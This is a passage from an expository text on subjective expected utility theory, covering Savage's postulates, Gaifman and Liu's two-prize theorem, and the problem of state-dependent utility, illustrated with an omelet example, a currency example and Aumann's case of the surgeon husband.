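The substitute cannot simply be an amount of utility, because Savage uses constant acts to derive utilities. He replaces consequences with their utilities only after proving his theorem, and from then on an act is a function from states to numbers.

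A sum of money is a better candidate. Suppose 12 dollars is as good to the cook as a six-egg omelet. A guest can pay the cook 12 dollars even if the egg is rotten, so "12 dollars" has a constant act. If the cook puts a price on each of the six consequences, the omelet table becomes a table of three gambles for money, and Savage's theorem can be applied to them.

Gaifman and Liu make two objections to this reply. They find it unclear what it means for 12 dollars to be equivalent to a six-egg omelet when the cook has to finish making the omelet. One could offer to let the cook throw out all the eggs and choose a money gamble instead, but they call this an "artificial dubious device". They also think it gives up the main attraction of Savage's system, its ability to evaluate consequences other than gains or losses of money and goods. Savage lists health, the approval of friends and the will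 of God among the things a consequence might involve.

The objection about meaning has an answer. The cook can compare "a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and nothing otherwise" with "12 dollars if the egg is good, and nothing otherwise". This comparison makes sense, and it gives the omelet a price in the state where it can occur. Comparing the omelet for certain with 12 dollars for certain doesn't help, because the first option is the impossible constant act.

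The reply still works only if 12 dollars is worth the same in every state, and it may not be. A cook who has just lost supper to a rotten egg can spend the 12 dollars on a takeaway meal, while for a cook with an omelet on the table it is just spare cash. The same condition must hold for every sum used as a price, so the reply has the same problem as the tennis racket example.

The other objection is stronger. If the cook prices everything in advance, Savage's theorem yields a utility for money, and the relative value of omelets and saucers comes from a price list the cook had to settle without the theory's help. Money again becomes the measure of everything else, as in de Finetti, although twice the money need not be twice as good. Gaifman and Liu keep the sound part of the reply, which is to restrict the comparison to states where the consequence can occur, but they use two prizes instead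 of a price for each consequence.

### Expected utility from two constant acts

Gaifman and Liu's theorem replaces the constant-acts assumption with the requirement of two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other. They presented it in 2015 and, in a somewhat different form, in 2018. It covers every consequence they call feasible, meaning that some act yields it on a non-null event. For a consequence no worse than the lower prize and no better than the top prize, the method is as follows.

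1. Choose two prizes that can be awarded in every state, and let *c*₁ and *c*₀ be the acts that award the better and the worse one for certain. Give the better prize utility 1 and the worse one utility 0.
2. Derive the agent's probability *P* from bets with these two prizes, exactly as Savage does.
3. Take a feasible consequence *a* and an event *A*, not null, on which some act yields it. Form the act that yields *a* on *A* and the lower prize in all other states.
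4. Find an event *B* inside *A* such that the agent is indifferent between this act and a bet on *B*, which yields the top prize on *B* and the lower prize elsewhere.
5. Let the utility of *a* be *P*(*B*)/*P*(*A*).

Cut-and-paste guarantees the act in step 3, since it matches an existing act on *A* and *c*₀ elsewhere. A suitable event *B* exists because events can be divided in any ratio. (In 2018 Gaifman and Liu also adapted the method to a smaller collection of events, for which the division may be only approximate.)

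Suppose the top prize in the omelet problem is a restaurant dinner paid for by a guest, and the lower prize is no supper, with all six eggs gone. Both can happen whether the sixth egg is good or rotten. From the bets the cook prefers, the guest works out that the cook's probability that the egg is good is 0.9. To do this, the guest had to offer a dinner if the egg is good and a dinner if it is rotten, which is much easier than offering "reversed bowl".

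The guest now asks about the six-egg omelet. One option gives the cook a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no supper if it is rotten. The other gives a restaurant dinner if the egg is good and a spinner lands in a marked part of its dial, and no supper otherwise. Suppose the cook regards the spinner as independent of the egg and is indifferent between the options when the marked part is 80 percent of the dial. The probability of the restaurant dinner is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the utility of the six-egg omelet is 0.72/0.9 = 0.8.

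If the egg is rotten, both options leave the cook without supper. By P2, the cook's preference between them does not depend on outcomes they share, so the rotten state can be ignored. The cook only has to decide whether, given a good egg, an omelet is as good as an 80 percent chance of dinner at a restaurant, and this comparison does not require an act that produces a good omelet from a rotten egg.

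The same procedure works for the other five consequences, each in its own column. The matching bets below are invented to agree with the earlier utilities, rescaled so that the six-egg omelet has utility 0.8 instead of 1.

| Consequence | Event where it can occur | Probability of that event | Probability of the matching bet | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-egg omelet | Good | 0.9 | 0.720 | 0.80 |
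| Six-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash | Good | 0.9 | 0.684 | 0.76 |
| Five-egg omelet, but a good egg destroyed | Good | 0.9 | 0.504 | 0.56 |
| Five-egg omelet | Rotten | 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| Five-egg omelet, plus a saucer to wash | Rotten | 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.60 |
| No omelet, with all five good eggs destroyed | Rotten | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

We can also see from the table why the cook must maximize expected utility. When the cook breaks the egg into a saucer, the consequence given a good egg is exactly as good as a bet with probability 0.684, so by P2 we can replace it with that bet and leave the cook indifferent. Given a rotten egg, we can replace the consequence with a bet of probability 0.060. The act is now a single bet on a restaurant dinner, and because the two winning events do not overlap, its probability of winning is 0.684 + 0.060 = 0.744. This is also the act's expected utility, 0.9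 × 0.76 + 0.1 × 0.60. In the same way, breaking the egg into the bowl is as good as a bet with probability 0.72, and throwing it away is as good as one with probability 0.568. The cook prefers the bet that is most likely to win, and so uses the saucer.

A consequence better or worse than both prizes needs a different comparison. (As printed, Gaifman and Liu's formulas can give the wrong utility for a consequence better than the top prize, but the repair is simple.) The traveller's problem has two real constant acts, staying at home and arriving by train, to which we assign utilities 0 and 1. Suppose that the flight runs with probability 0.8 and that arriving by plane is better than either. We compare two acts. In one, the traveller arrives by train whenever the flight runs. In the other, the traveller arrives by plane, but only in some of the cases where the flight runs. Both acts otherwise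 leave the traveller at home. We reduce the probability of arriving by plane until the two acts are equally good. If that probability is then 0.5, arriving by plane has utility 0.8/0.5 = 1.6.

Suppose that, given a cancelled flight, the traveller is indifferent between staying at home and an even chance of being stranded at the airport or arriving by train. Being stranded then has utility −1. The plane's expected utility is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.08, slightly more than the train's 1. This calculation does not require the traveller to consider arriving on a flight that did not run.

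Narens had already paired consequences with events and a fixed baseline in a theory published in 1976. As Fishburn describes it, the agent ranks options of the form "this consequence if that event obtains, and nothing otherwise". These options include every pairing of a consequence with a possible event, so the cook would again have to rank getting a six-egg omelet if the egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu require only the pairings that some act in the domain already contains.

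### What the theorem still assumes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the outcome as "essentially Savage's result". But in Savage's theorem the utility of a consequence does not depend on the state, and two constant acts and P1 to P6 are not enough to guarantee this. P3 ensures it only for consequences that have constant acts, and the six-egg omelet no longer has one. Suppose that friends may drop in for supper, with probability 2/3 given a good egg, and that the omelet has utility 0.9 if they come and 0.6 if they do not. The cook violates none of the six postulates, and the omelet's average utility given a good egg is still 0.8, but no single number gives its value on every event.

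In their 2015 version of the theorem, Gaifman and Liu let the utility of a consequence depend on the event in which the agent obtains it, and they accepted that two acts with the same consequences and probabilities might not be equally good. In their 2018 version, they assigned one utility to each feasible consequence, which requires the further assumption that a consequence is equally good wherever it can occur.

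The addition has little downside, because the cook can now freely use the fine consequences that caused so much trouble for Savage. "A six-egg omelet shared with friends" and "a six-egg omelet eaten alone" can be separate consequences with separate utilities, and neither needs a constant act. The dilemma between coarse and fine consequences remains only for the two prizes.

The theorem applies only to acts with finitely many consequences. For other acts, P1 to P6 do not settle the ranking. Savage constructed preferences that satisfy all six postulates and agree with expected utility for all acts with finitely many consequences but not for some acts with infinitely many. He introduced P7 to exclude such cases, but his version of P7 requires the missing constant acts. Gaifman and Liu think that a modified P7 might extend their theorem, but they do not supply one. Hartmann's proof also does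 not apply without P7, so P3 has to be assumed for the two prizes.

Gaifman and Liu do not regard the restriction as a serious loss, since they think a theory of decision should handle choices among finitely many options with finitely many consequences. Savage had some sympathy for this view. He observed that there are only finitely many possible lengths of a human life if one rounds to the nearest microsecond and ignores lives of more than a thousand years. But he resisted the conclusion that infinite sets are irrelevant in practice, because they simplify much of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his system is meant as a philosophical foundation for personal probability rather than a piece of applied mathematics. This is a good reply, because the mathematical convenience of infinite sets is no reason to think that a rational agent must rank impossible acts.

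The later theory in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) also begins with two constant acts but gives up more of Savage's approach. It assumes that the agent can replace any act's consequences on an event with either of two fixed prizes, and that using the better prize never produces a worse act than using the other. Savage first establishes expected utility for all acts with finitely many consequences, which the paper points out is not feasible if some of those acts are missing from the domain. One then cannot infer the utility of a consequence from the value of its constant act, as most theories do. The theory therefore has one function for the value of acts and another for the utility of consequences, with no direct link between them. The paper suggests that this may suit cases in which an agent chooses acts by one standard and the person it acts for judges them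 by their consequences.

Gaifman and Liu's theorem also keeps P6, so the cook needs the spinner, or something equally divisible, as well as the egg. It still requires two prizes, each possible in every state, and the agent must prefer the same one given every non-null event. A restaurant dinner meets these conditions in the kitchen, and arriving by train may meet them for the traveller. P3 requires the better prize to stay better, but how much better it is could still vary from state to state. If it does, a different pair of prizes could give the same cook a different probability that the egg is good.

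## Which prizes count as constant, and how the probability depends on it

The guest in the kitchen used restaurant dinners as prizes and concluded that the cook's probability for a good egg was 0.9. Suppose the guest had instead offered 12 dollars in cash, which is worth twice as much to the cook if the egg is rotten, because the cook may then have to buy supper. In the cook's preferences, a cash bet on a good egg has a weight of 0.9 × 1, and one on a rotten egg has a weight of 0.1 × 2. Since 0.9/1.1 is about 0.82, the cook is indifferent between winning 12 dollars if the egg is good and having an 82 percent chance of winning it on a spinner. A guest who assumes that cash is equally valuable in both states will conclude that the cook's probability for a good egg is 0.82.

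Both sets of bets come from the same cook on the same evening, and neither violates any postulate. To know that dinners are the right prize, the guest must know that a dinner is equally good for the cook whichever way the egg turns out. The guest cannot learn this from the cook's preferences among acts.

### Trading belief against value

A utility is state-dependent if the same prize can have one utility in one state and a different utility in another. Let *U*(*s*, *x*) be the utility of consequence *x* in state *s*, and *p*(*s*) the agent's probability for *s*. The expected utility of an act *f* is the sum of *p*(*s*)*U*(*s*, *f*(*s*)) over all states. Now take any other probability *q* that is positive wherever *p* is, and rescale the utilities to match:

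*V*(*s*, *x*) = (*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)) × *U*(*s*, *x*).

Multiplying both sides by *q*(*s*) gives *q*(*s*)*V*(*s*, *x*) = *p*(*s*)*U*(*s*, *x*) for every state and consequence. Each act therefore has the same expected utility under *q* and *V* as under *p* and *U*, so the two pairs rank the acts the same way.

For example, the confident cook gives a good egg a probability of 0.9. We can instead assign the cook a probability of 0.5 and multiply all utilities by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 if the egg is good and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 if it is rotten.

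| Act | Probability 0.9, original utilities | Probability 0.5, rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Break into saucer | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93 | 0.5 × 1.71 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.93 |
| Break into bowl | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 | 0.5 × 1.80 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.90 |
| Throw away | 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.71 | 0.5 × 1.26 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.71 |
| Reversed bowl | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |

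The confident and hopeful cooks disagreed about "reversed bowl", but these two descriptions give the same ranking of all 36 acts, and would still do so if we added any number of acts that depend on coins and spinners. Even an agent's ranking of the full act domain therefore doesn't settle which description is right.

Savage's theorem does say that the probability is unique, and it is, given a utility that doesn't vary with the state. Baccelli (2021) calls this uniqueness claim correct but "significantly incomplete" in *Expected Utility in 3D*. P3 and P4 guarantee that some state-independent utility fits the agent's preferences. They do not guarantee that it is the agent's real utility, because infinitely many state-dependent ones fit equally well. One could credit every agent who satisfies the postulates with the same uniform probability over a finite set of states, however differently they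 behave, and put all the differences between them into their utilities. (Savage's own theorem needs infinitely many states, but Baccelli uses finitely many for simplicity, and the argument is the same.)

Even a probability of zero may not reflect what the agent believes. Savage gives probability zero to every null event, meaning one that makes no difference to any of the agent's preferences. But an event the agent thinks quite likely is also null if all prizes would be equally worthless to the agent if it happened. If an event does make a difference to some preference, we can infer only that its probability is above zero.

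This leaves desires better determined than beliefs. In any state that is not null, *V* is *U* multiplied by a positive number, so both functions give the agent the same ranking of prizes and the same attitude to risk in that state. The products *p*(*s*)*U*(*s*, *x*) are also fixed, apart from the usual choice of scale and zero points. They are enough to predict how the agent will choose among acts, but we cannot say how much of each product is belief.

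### Dollars and yen

In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane published an example in which both descriptions of the agent look natural. The cook's rescaled pair may look like a mathematical trick, since few people would think of assigning utilities of 1.71 and 0.15 to the two saucer outcomes. In the 1990 example, an agent will receive dollars or yen and is uncertain only about the exchange rate, which will be 100, 125 or 150 yen to the dollar. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that within each state twice as much money is twice as good.

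The agent is indifferent among three tickets. Each pays one dollar at a different one of the three rates and nothing at the other two. If a dollar is worth the same at every rate, the agent must assign each rate a probability of 1/3.

Someone who thinks in yen would describe these tickets differently. They pay 100 yen if the rate is 100, 125 yen if it is 125, and 150 yen if it is 150. If a yen is worth the same at every rate, the agent's indifference means that

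100 × *q*₁ = 125 × *q*₂ = 150 × *q*₃.

The agent accepts a smaller prize on the first ticket, so it must consider that rate more likely. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, they are 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

| Exchange rate | Value of 1,000 yen | Probability if dollars are constant | Probability if yen are constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 yen to the dollar | $10.00 | .3333 | .4054 |
| 125 yen to the dollar | $8.00 | .3333 | .3243 |
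| 150 yen to the dollar | $6.67 | .3333 | .2703 |

The preferences are the same in both columns, because any act that pays yen can also be described as paying dollars. For example, the act "a thousand yen whatever happens" pays 10 dollars, 8 dollars or 6.67 dollars depending on the rate. It is a constant act if the consequences are sums of yen, but a gamble if they are sums of dollars. If we add coin tosses to satisfy P6 and limit the size of the prizes, the agent satisfies all of Savage's postulates under either description, and the theorem gives a unique probability for each.

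The postulates forbid treating both currencies as constant at once. The agent prefers 125 yen to one dollar if the rate is 100, and prefers the dollar if the rate is 150, so its preferences would violate P3 if the list of consequences included both sums. But P3 does not determine which currency to remove from the list. The constant prize might also be a bundle of one dollar and 125 yen, for a traveller who spends in both countries, and the same preferences then give probabilities of about .370, .329 and .301.

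Now suppose that the agent lives and shops in Ohio, that dollars really do have constant value for it, and that it thinks the three rates equally likely. A bookmaker in Tokyo wants to learn its beliefs and offers a ticket that pays 1,000 yen if the rate is 100 yen to the dollar. Both the price and the prize are paid in yen once the rate is known. To the agent, the ticket is a one-in-three chance of 10 dollars, worth 3.33 dollars. Each yen of the price costs it 1, 0.8 or 0.67 cents depending on the rate, an average of 0.822 cents. It will therefore pay up to 405 yen, and the bookmaker writes down a probability of .405.

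The agent answered honestly and the bookmaker divided correctly, but the bookmaker mistakenly treated the yen as a fixed unit of value. A yen buys this agent the most in the state it is betting on. More bets in yen would not expose the mistake, since all the answers fit .4054, .3243 and .2703 perfectly. Learning that the agent ranks dollar bets as if the rates were equally likely would not help either, unless the bookmaker also knew which currency mattered to the agent. An agent in Osaka who held the probabilities in the yen column and cared only about yen would give identical answers to every question in either currency, and for that agent the dollar bets would be the misleading ones.

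### The anomaly in Savage's small worlds

Savage had already come across something similar in section 5.5 of his book, which discusses small worlds. These are simplified decision problems whose states and consequences leave out detail that a fuller description would contain. A consequence in the small world, such as owning a convertible, is an act in the fuller world, because its value depends on things the small world leaves out. Savage found that an agent could satisfy all seven postulates in both worlds and still assign the same event a different probability in each.

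The example of Jones and his convertible illustrates this, with invented numbers. In the small world, the states specify only whether his holiday is long or short, and the prizes are a convertible and no car. In the fuller world, the states also specify the weather, his family's health and other details. Suppose that in the fuller world a long holiday has probability 0.5. Averaged over everything else, a convertible is 0.9 better than no car if the holiday is long, and 0.3 better if it is short. A bet that pays a convertible on a long holiday then adds 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to Jones's expected utility, and a bet that pays one on a short holiday adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. In the small world, a convertible has the same value whether the holiday is long or short, so the probabilities must account for the first bet adding three times as much as the second. Jones's small-world probability for a long holiday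 therefore has to be 0.75.

In general, if *P* is the probability in the fuller world, the small world gives an event *B* the probability

*Q*(*B*) = *P*(*B*) × *D*(*B*)/*D*,

where *D*(*B*) is how much better the good prize is than the bad one on average given *B*, and *D* is how much better it is on average overall. The two probabilities agree on every event only if *D*(*B*) is the same for all events that are not null. Savage called a small world that satisfies the postulates a pseudo-microcosm, and reserved "microcosm" for one whose probability also matches the fuller world's. He thought it unlikely that anyone would mistake the former for the latter, but admitted that he had no practical test for telling them apart. Jones certainly has none while he stays inside the small world, because *D*(*B*) is an average over the details it omits.

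Savage blamed the anomaly on the construction of small worlds. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane argued instead that it is another case of two equivalent descriptions that treat different acts as constant. The small world treats "a convertible" as constant. In the fuller world, a convertible is a gamble, and only something of fixed utility is constant. The currency example shows that their diagnosis is right. Its two descriptions have the same three states and neither omits anything the other includes, but the probabilities still differ. Leaving out detail makes it easy to mistake a gamble for a constant prize, but the mistake can also happen when nothing is left out.

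On this diagnosis, adding detail to a small world until nothing relevant is missing would not remove the problem, though it might if the small world were the cause. Someone would still have to decide which prizes keep their value from state to state, and no ranking of acts determines that.

### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

The economist Robert Aumann put another case to Savage in a letter of 8 January 1971, which Jacques Drèze first printed in a 1987 volume of his own essays. A man's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that she may not survive. He loves her, and money would be worth much less to him without her. He may therefore prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on her death, even if he thinks survival and death are equally likely.

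Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr. Smith and makes him a surgeon who knows the procedure. His beliefs matter because his wife may rely on his opinion when deciding whether to have the operation. Baccelli then considers four ways her death might change what money is worth to him. In each case, *x* dollars have utility *x* if she lives.

| Mr. Smith if his wife dies | Utility of *x* dollars then | His real probability that she dies | Result of Savage's method |
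|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √*x* | 1/2 | No consistent ordering of events; P4 fails |
| Ascetic | −*x* | 1/3 | Her death ranks below an impossible event; P3 fails |
| Devastated | The same for every *x* | 1/2 | All postulates hold; probability 0 |
| Downhearted | *x*/2 | 1/2 | All postulates hold; probability 1/3 |

The cautious husband breaks P4 because the prize affects which event he would rather bet on. Suppose he can bet either on his wife's death or on some event of probability 1/10 in which she survives. For a prize of 100 dollars, the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he prefers the other. For a prize of 9 dollars, the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the bet on her death. Baccelli points out that this is not irrational. P4 requires the same attitude to risk in every state, but a person can reasonably be more cautious after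 a bereavement.

A decision theorist who tests the postulates will find that one fails for the cautious and ascetic husbands, but the same tests would not expose the downhearted husband. He values each dollar half as much if his wife dies, so his bets make survival look twice as likely as death. Mrs. Smith therefore goes into the operation believing that her husband, the surgeon, gives her two chances in three of surviving, when he actually gives her one in two. The devastated husband's bets would lead her to think that the operation cannot fail.

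Savage replied that "50 dollars" needs a fuller description, such as "50 dollars, and the operation has succeeded". With prizes described this way, Mr. Smith's preferences no longer conflict with P3 and P4.

Fine consequences have the usual drawback that, as Baccelli notes, the domain now contains an act that yields this consequence even in states where the operation fails. Savage accepted this. He told Aumann that he could contemplate the lady's dying medically and yet being restored in good health to her husband. If Mr. Smith can rank such acts too, one could offer him bets in which his wife is alive at the end whether or not the operation succeeds. The money would then be worth the same to him either way, and his bets would reveal his beliefs.

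So the reply works for an agent who can form preferences about miracles and takes them at face value. It does not help Mrs. Smith, who can only offer her husband bets that leave her dead if the operation kills her. The algebra also applies to the enlarged domain, so the theorist must still assume that "50 dollars, and she is alive" is worth the same in every state. That is much easier to believe of this consequence than of "50 dollars", but it is still an assumption about the husband, not something we can infer from his preferences.

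The difficulty is even clearer when the bettor may die. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) argues that it makes no sense to assume the same consequences in every state when there is a risk of death or serious injury. Mrs. Smith might bet on her own operation, but if she dies, nobody can give her 50 dollars to spend.

Baccelli also objects that redescribing the consequences rules out state-dependent utility altogether, even in insurance economics, where the standard assumption is that the value of money to people depends on their health. This objection seems less serious, because Savage could say that he redescribes the insured person's situation without denying anything about it. The impossible acts are a real difficulty, though, and Savage did not claim to have settled the matter. According to Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification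 by proxy*, he conceded to Aumann that the problem was serious and added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along".

One could also deny that there is a problem, because by Savage's definition of likelihood the downhearted husband does consider survival more likely. This position is consistent, and it has no drawback if the aim is only to predict which acts he will choose. But Mrs. Smith wanted to know what her surgeon expects to happen, and under this definition she can no longer learn that from his "probability".

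Using the rescaled pair of probability and utility can also lead to wrong predictions when the agent can influence the events. When the agent can't, and everyone agrees how likely each state made the new evidence, the real and rescaled pairs lead to the same new preferences, because the evidence multiplies *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) by the same factor. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes an insurer who represents a customer's present preferences correctly but with the wrong probabilities and utilities. When new information calls for a new policy, the insurer may offer one that the customer would accept but that no longer gives the customer a reason to take the precautions the insurer is counting on.

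### Ranking prizes together with states

If ordinary bets yield only the product of probability and utility, one could try to measure utility separately and divide. The economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind based a repair on this idea. Karni and Schmeidler began it in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), where they set out to determine probability and utility without restricting how preferences in one state relate to preferences in another.

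The agent ranks lotteries with specified odds. Each prize combines a sum of money with a state, such as "100 dollars, and the operation has succeeded". If a lottery gives a 70 percent chance of prizes in which Mrs. Smith survives, her husband is to evaluate it as though her chance of survival were 70 percent, whatever he really thinks. His preferences therefore reflect only how much he values each prize, not his own beliefs about whether she will survive.

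For the downhearted husband, the procedure might go as follows (the numbers are invented to fit his utilities).

1. Ordinary bets show that he is indifferent between winning 50 dollars if she survives and winning 100 dollars if she dies. Since his utility for money is proportional to the sum within each state, 100 dollars counts for twice as much in his bets if she survives.
2. Give "100 dollars, and she lives" utility 1 and "nothing, and she dies" utility 0. He is indifferent between "nothing, and she lives" for certain and a lottery with 9,998 chances in 10,000 of the best pair and 2 of the worst, so "nothing, and she lives" has utility 0.9998. By the same method, "100 dollars, and she dies" has utility 0.0001.
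3. Winning 100 dollars therefore adds 0.0002 if she lives and 0.0001 if she dies. It is worth twice as much to him if she lives, which accounts for the whole difference in his bets.
4. His probabilities for her survival and her death must then be equal, so each is 1/2.

The method also requires Mr. Smith's two rankings to agree on which gambles for money he prefers given that his wife survives, and on which he prefers given that she dies. If they do, the method recovers the beliefs of the cautious and ascetic husbands as well. It cannot find the devastated husband's probability, since no bet on his wife's death would move him. But it can show that this is because he would not care about money if she died, not because he is certain that she will live.

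Karni, Schmeidler and Vind's 1983 method requires less, using only lotteries that all give the states the same stated odds. Mr. Smith therefore has to consider what he would choose if he believed those odds. Baccelli reports a proof by Karni and Philippe Mongin that this is not enough to determine his beliefs uniquely. That also requires comparisons like those in step 2, between lotteries that give his wife different chances of survival. In 1990, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem that needs no prize of constant value. It uses hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state.

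None of the new lotteries is self-contradictory, because no pair puts a living wife in a state where the operation killed her. The repair therefore avoids the impossible acts in Savage's reply. But it requires preferences that Savage's theory did not, and these are hypothetical in a different way. Baccelli calls them "impossible choices". Mr. Smith surely prefers "100 dollars, and she lives" to "nothing, and she dies", but he can never choose between them, because his wife's survival is not on offer and an agent who maximizes expected utility always chooses with one set of beliefs about the states. Step 2 also needs precise answers. Most husbands could say which pair they prefer, but Mr. Smith may never have had occasion to decide whether the right number is 9,998 or 9,990.

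### Do bets reveal beliefs?

Baccelli concludes that if the agent cannot influence the events, we have to go beyond its choices to identify its beliefs. Dreze and Rustichini likewise find in their survey that observable choices do not identify the probabilities in such cases, and they suggest turning to hypothetical preferences. Economists who want to define beliefs entirely through choices must therefore either abandon that definition or stop attributing beliefs about such events to the agent.

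The qualification about influence matters because Mr. Smith would face something like the comparison in step 2 if he could pay for a safer hospital. Drèze built a theory on cases of this kind, which economists call moral hazard. These cases help because the algebra rescales the utility in each state by a single factor, *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), and a factor that fits one act usually won't fit another when the probabilities change from act to act. The probabilities change in this way if the agent tries harder when more depends on success.

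Baccelli (2019) shows in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that no alternative fits if the probabilities vary enough, which roughly means in as many independent ways as there are states. The result assumes that effort does not lower the agent's utility and that the way a prize's utility depends on the state does not vary with the act. The argument holds whatever the reason the probabilities vary. Some agents have a set of probabilities instead of just one, and judge each act by the probability least favourable to it. Such an agent can use different probabilities for different acts even if it has no influence on events, so under the same assumptions its choices can reveal its beliefs. Choices cannot reveal the beliefs of an agent that has no influence on events and maximizes expected utility with a single probability, as Savage's theorem describes.

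Influence is not guaranteed to solve the problem either, as *Expected Utility in 3D* shows. Suppose an act pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. One agent has no influence, gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and values money in proportion to its amount. The act is worth 9.8 + 15 + 0.2 = 25 to this agent. Another agent can work to make the good outcomes likelier. For this act the probabilities become 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35, but because the effort is burdensome, *x* units of money have utility √*x*. The expected utility is (12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1)/35 = 5, and since √25 = 5, the act is again worth 25. Matching probabilities and utilities exist for other acts too, so an agent who works to change the odds can have the same preferences as one who has no influence over them.

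Tsakas instead keeps ordinary bets but changes what they are about. In his example a man is paralysed, and his wife values money more if he recovers, so her bets on his recovery are a misleading guide to how likely she thinks it is. He is also in a drug trial, and she knows that he had an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo, but not which he got. Suppose she does not care which it was once she knows whether he has recovered. Then, if he recovers, money is worth the same to her whichever he got, so bets about the drug that pay out only if he recovers reveal how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug, given that he recovers. The same holds for bets that pay out only if he does not recover.

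Suppose the bets give a probability of 0.6 for the drug if he recovers and 0.4 if he does not (invented numbers). Since the overall chance of the drug is 0.5, her probability *r* for his recovery must satisfy 0.6*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* is 0.5. The probability that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.5 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.4. Tsakas wants this number because it is what she would have believed without the trial.

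The method does not refute Baccelli, since the wife's bets alone don't show that she is indifferent to the treatment itself. Tsakas compares the assumption that she is indifferent to those behind instrumental variables, which statisticians use to estimate a cause's effect through a third factor that influences the outcome only through that cause. The new assumption is easier to defend than the one it replaces, and one can look for a case where it is plausible. It would fail here if the drug had lasting side effects, because the wife would then care which treatment her husband had received even after he was walking again.

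## Continuity and the infinitely divisible state space

Suppose the guest knows which prizes are equally good for the cook in every state and how good each of the six consequences is. The cook's preferences can still be consistent with a wide range of probabilities for a good egg, because the omelet problem has only two states. Savage needs far more events than two states provide to derive a single probability from a ranking, and P6 guarantees that they exist.

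### One ranking, many probabilities

Simpler utilities than the earlier ones make the gap easy to see. A six-egg omelet has utility 1, no omelet has utility 0, and a five-egg omelet has utility 0.5, whether or not a good egg was wasted. Washing a saucer subtracts 0.25. If *p* is the probability that the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl has an expected utility of *p*, breaking it into the saucer 0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*), and throwing it away 0.5. A doubtful cook has a *p* of 0.6, and a trusting cook has a *p* of 0.95.

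| Act | Doubtful cook (0.6) | Trusting cook (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Break into saucer | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| Throw away | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two cooks rank the acts in the same order, as does every cook who gives the egg a probability above 1/2 of being good, and the order reverses for probabilities below 1/2. The guest can infer from the two cooks' ranking only that the cook thinks the egg is more likely to be good than rotten.

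The difference would matter in other decisions. "Foresight", for example, is 0.2 better than the bowl for the doubtful cook but only 0.025 better for the trusting one.

Ranking all 36 acts would help somewhat. The doubtful cook prefers throwing the egg away (0.50) to "blind saucer" (0.45), while the trusting cook, who values "blind saucer" at 0.7125, has the opposite preference. But all the utilities here are multiples of 0.25, so the largest possible loss in one state is four times the smallest possible gain in the other. Once the odds of a good egg exceed four to one, any two acts with different utilities in the good state are ranked by those utilities. Cooks with probabilities of 0.81 and 0.99 for a good egg therefore rank all 36 acts identically.

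Gaifman and Liu mention an exception. If an agent is indifferent between winning a prize on one event and winning it on another, the two events have the same probability for that agent. Enough such indifferences can fix every probability in a finite problem, but the cook would have them only by luck.

### Adding ten coin tosses

Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times while the cook is deciding. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails, and the egg can be good or rotten with each, so the problem has 2,048 states. Assume for now that the cook considers the sequences equally likely.

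The guest lets the cook choose between winning a restaurant dinner if the egg is good and winning the same dinner if the ten tosses produce any sequence on a list. The doubtful cook prefers the bet on the egg when the list has 614 sequences, and prefers the list when it has 615. The cook's probability is therefore between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or roughly 0.5996 and 0.6006. The trusting cook switches between 972 and 973 sequences, so that cook's probability is between about 0.9492 and 0.9502. The guest can find the switching point with ten questions by starting with a list of 512 sequences and halving the remaining range each time. An eleventh toss would halve the width of the interval.

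The guest used only a few acts, but Savage's agent must rank every possible act. Even without the dinner, the original six consequences now give 6²⁰⁴⁸ acts, a number with 1,594 digits.

### What P6 requires

Under P6, the small-events postulate, any strict preference between two acts survives a change of consequence on a small enough event. Savage first states a version for events, which he calls P6′. If *C* is strictly more likely than *B*, the states can be divided into finitely many events such that *C* is still strictly more likely than the union of *B* with any one of them. This is P6 applied to bets, because changing a bet on *B* so that it gives the better prize throughout an event *E* makes it a bet on "*B* or *E*". P6′ is enough to derive probabilities, but Savage needs the stronger P6 for utilities.

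For example, the doubtful cook considers a good egg strictly more likely than a list of 614 sequences. The difference in probability is only about 0.0004 and each sequence has a probability of about 0.001, so adding one more sequence to the list would reverse the order. With twelve tosses, the cook can divide the states into 4,096 sequences, each with a probability of about 0.00024, and add any one of them to the list without reversing the order. But twelve tosses also make closer comparisons possible. The cook now considers a good egg more likely than 2,457 of the 4,096 sequences and less likely than 2,458, and needs still more tosses to satisfy P6′ for that comparison.

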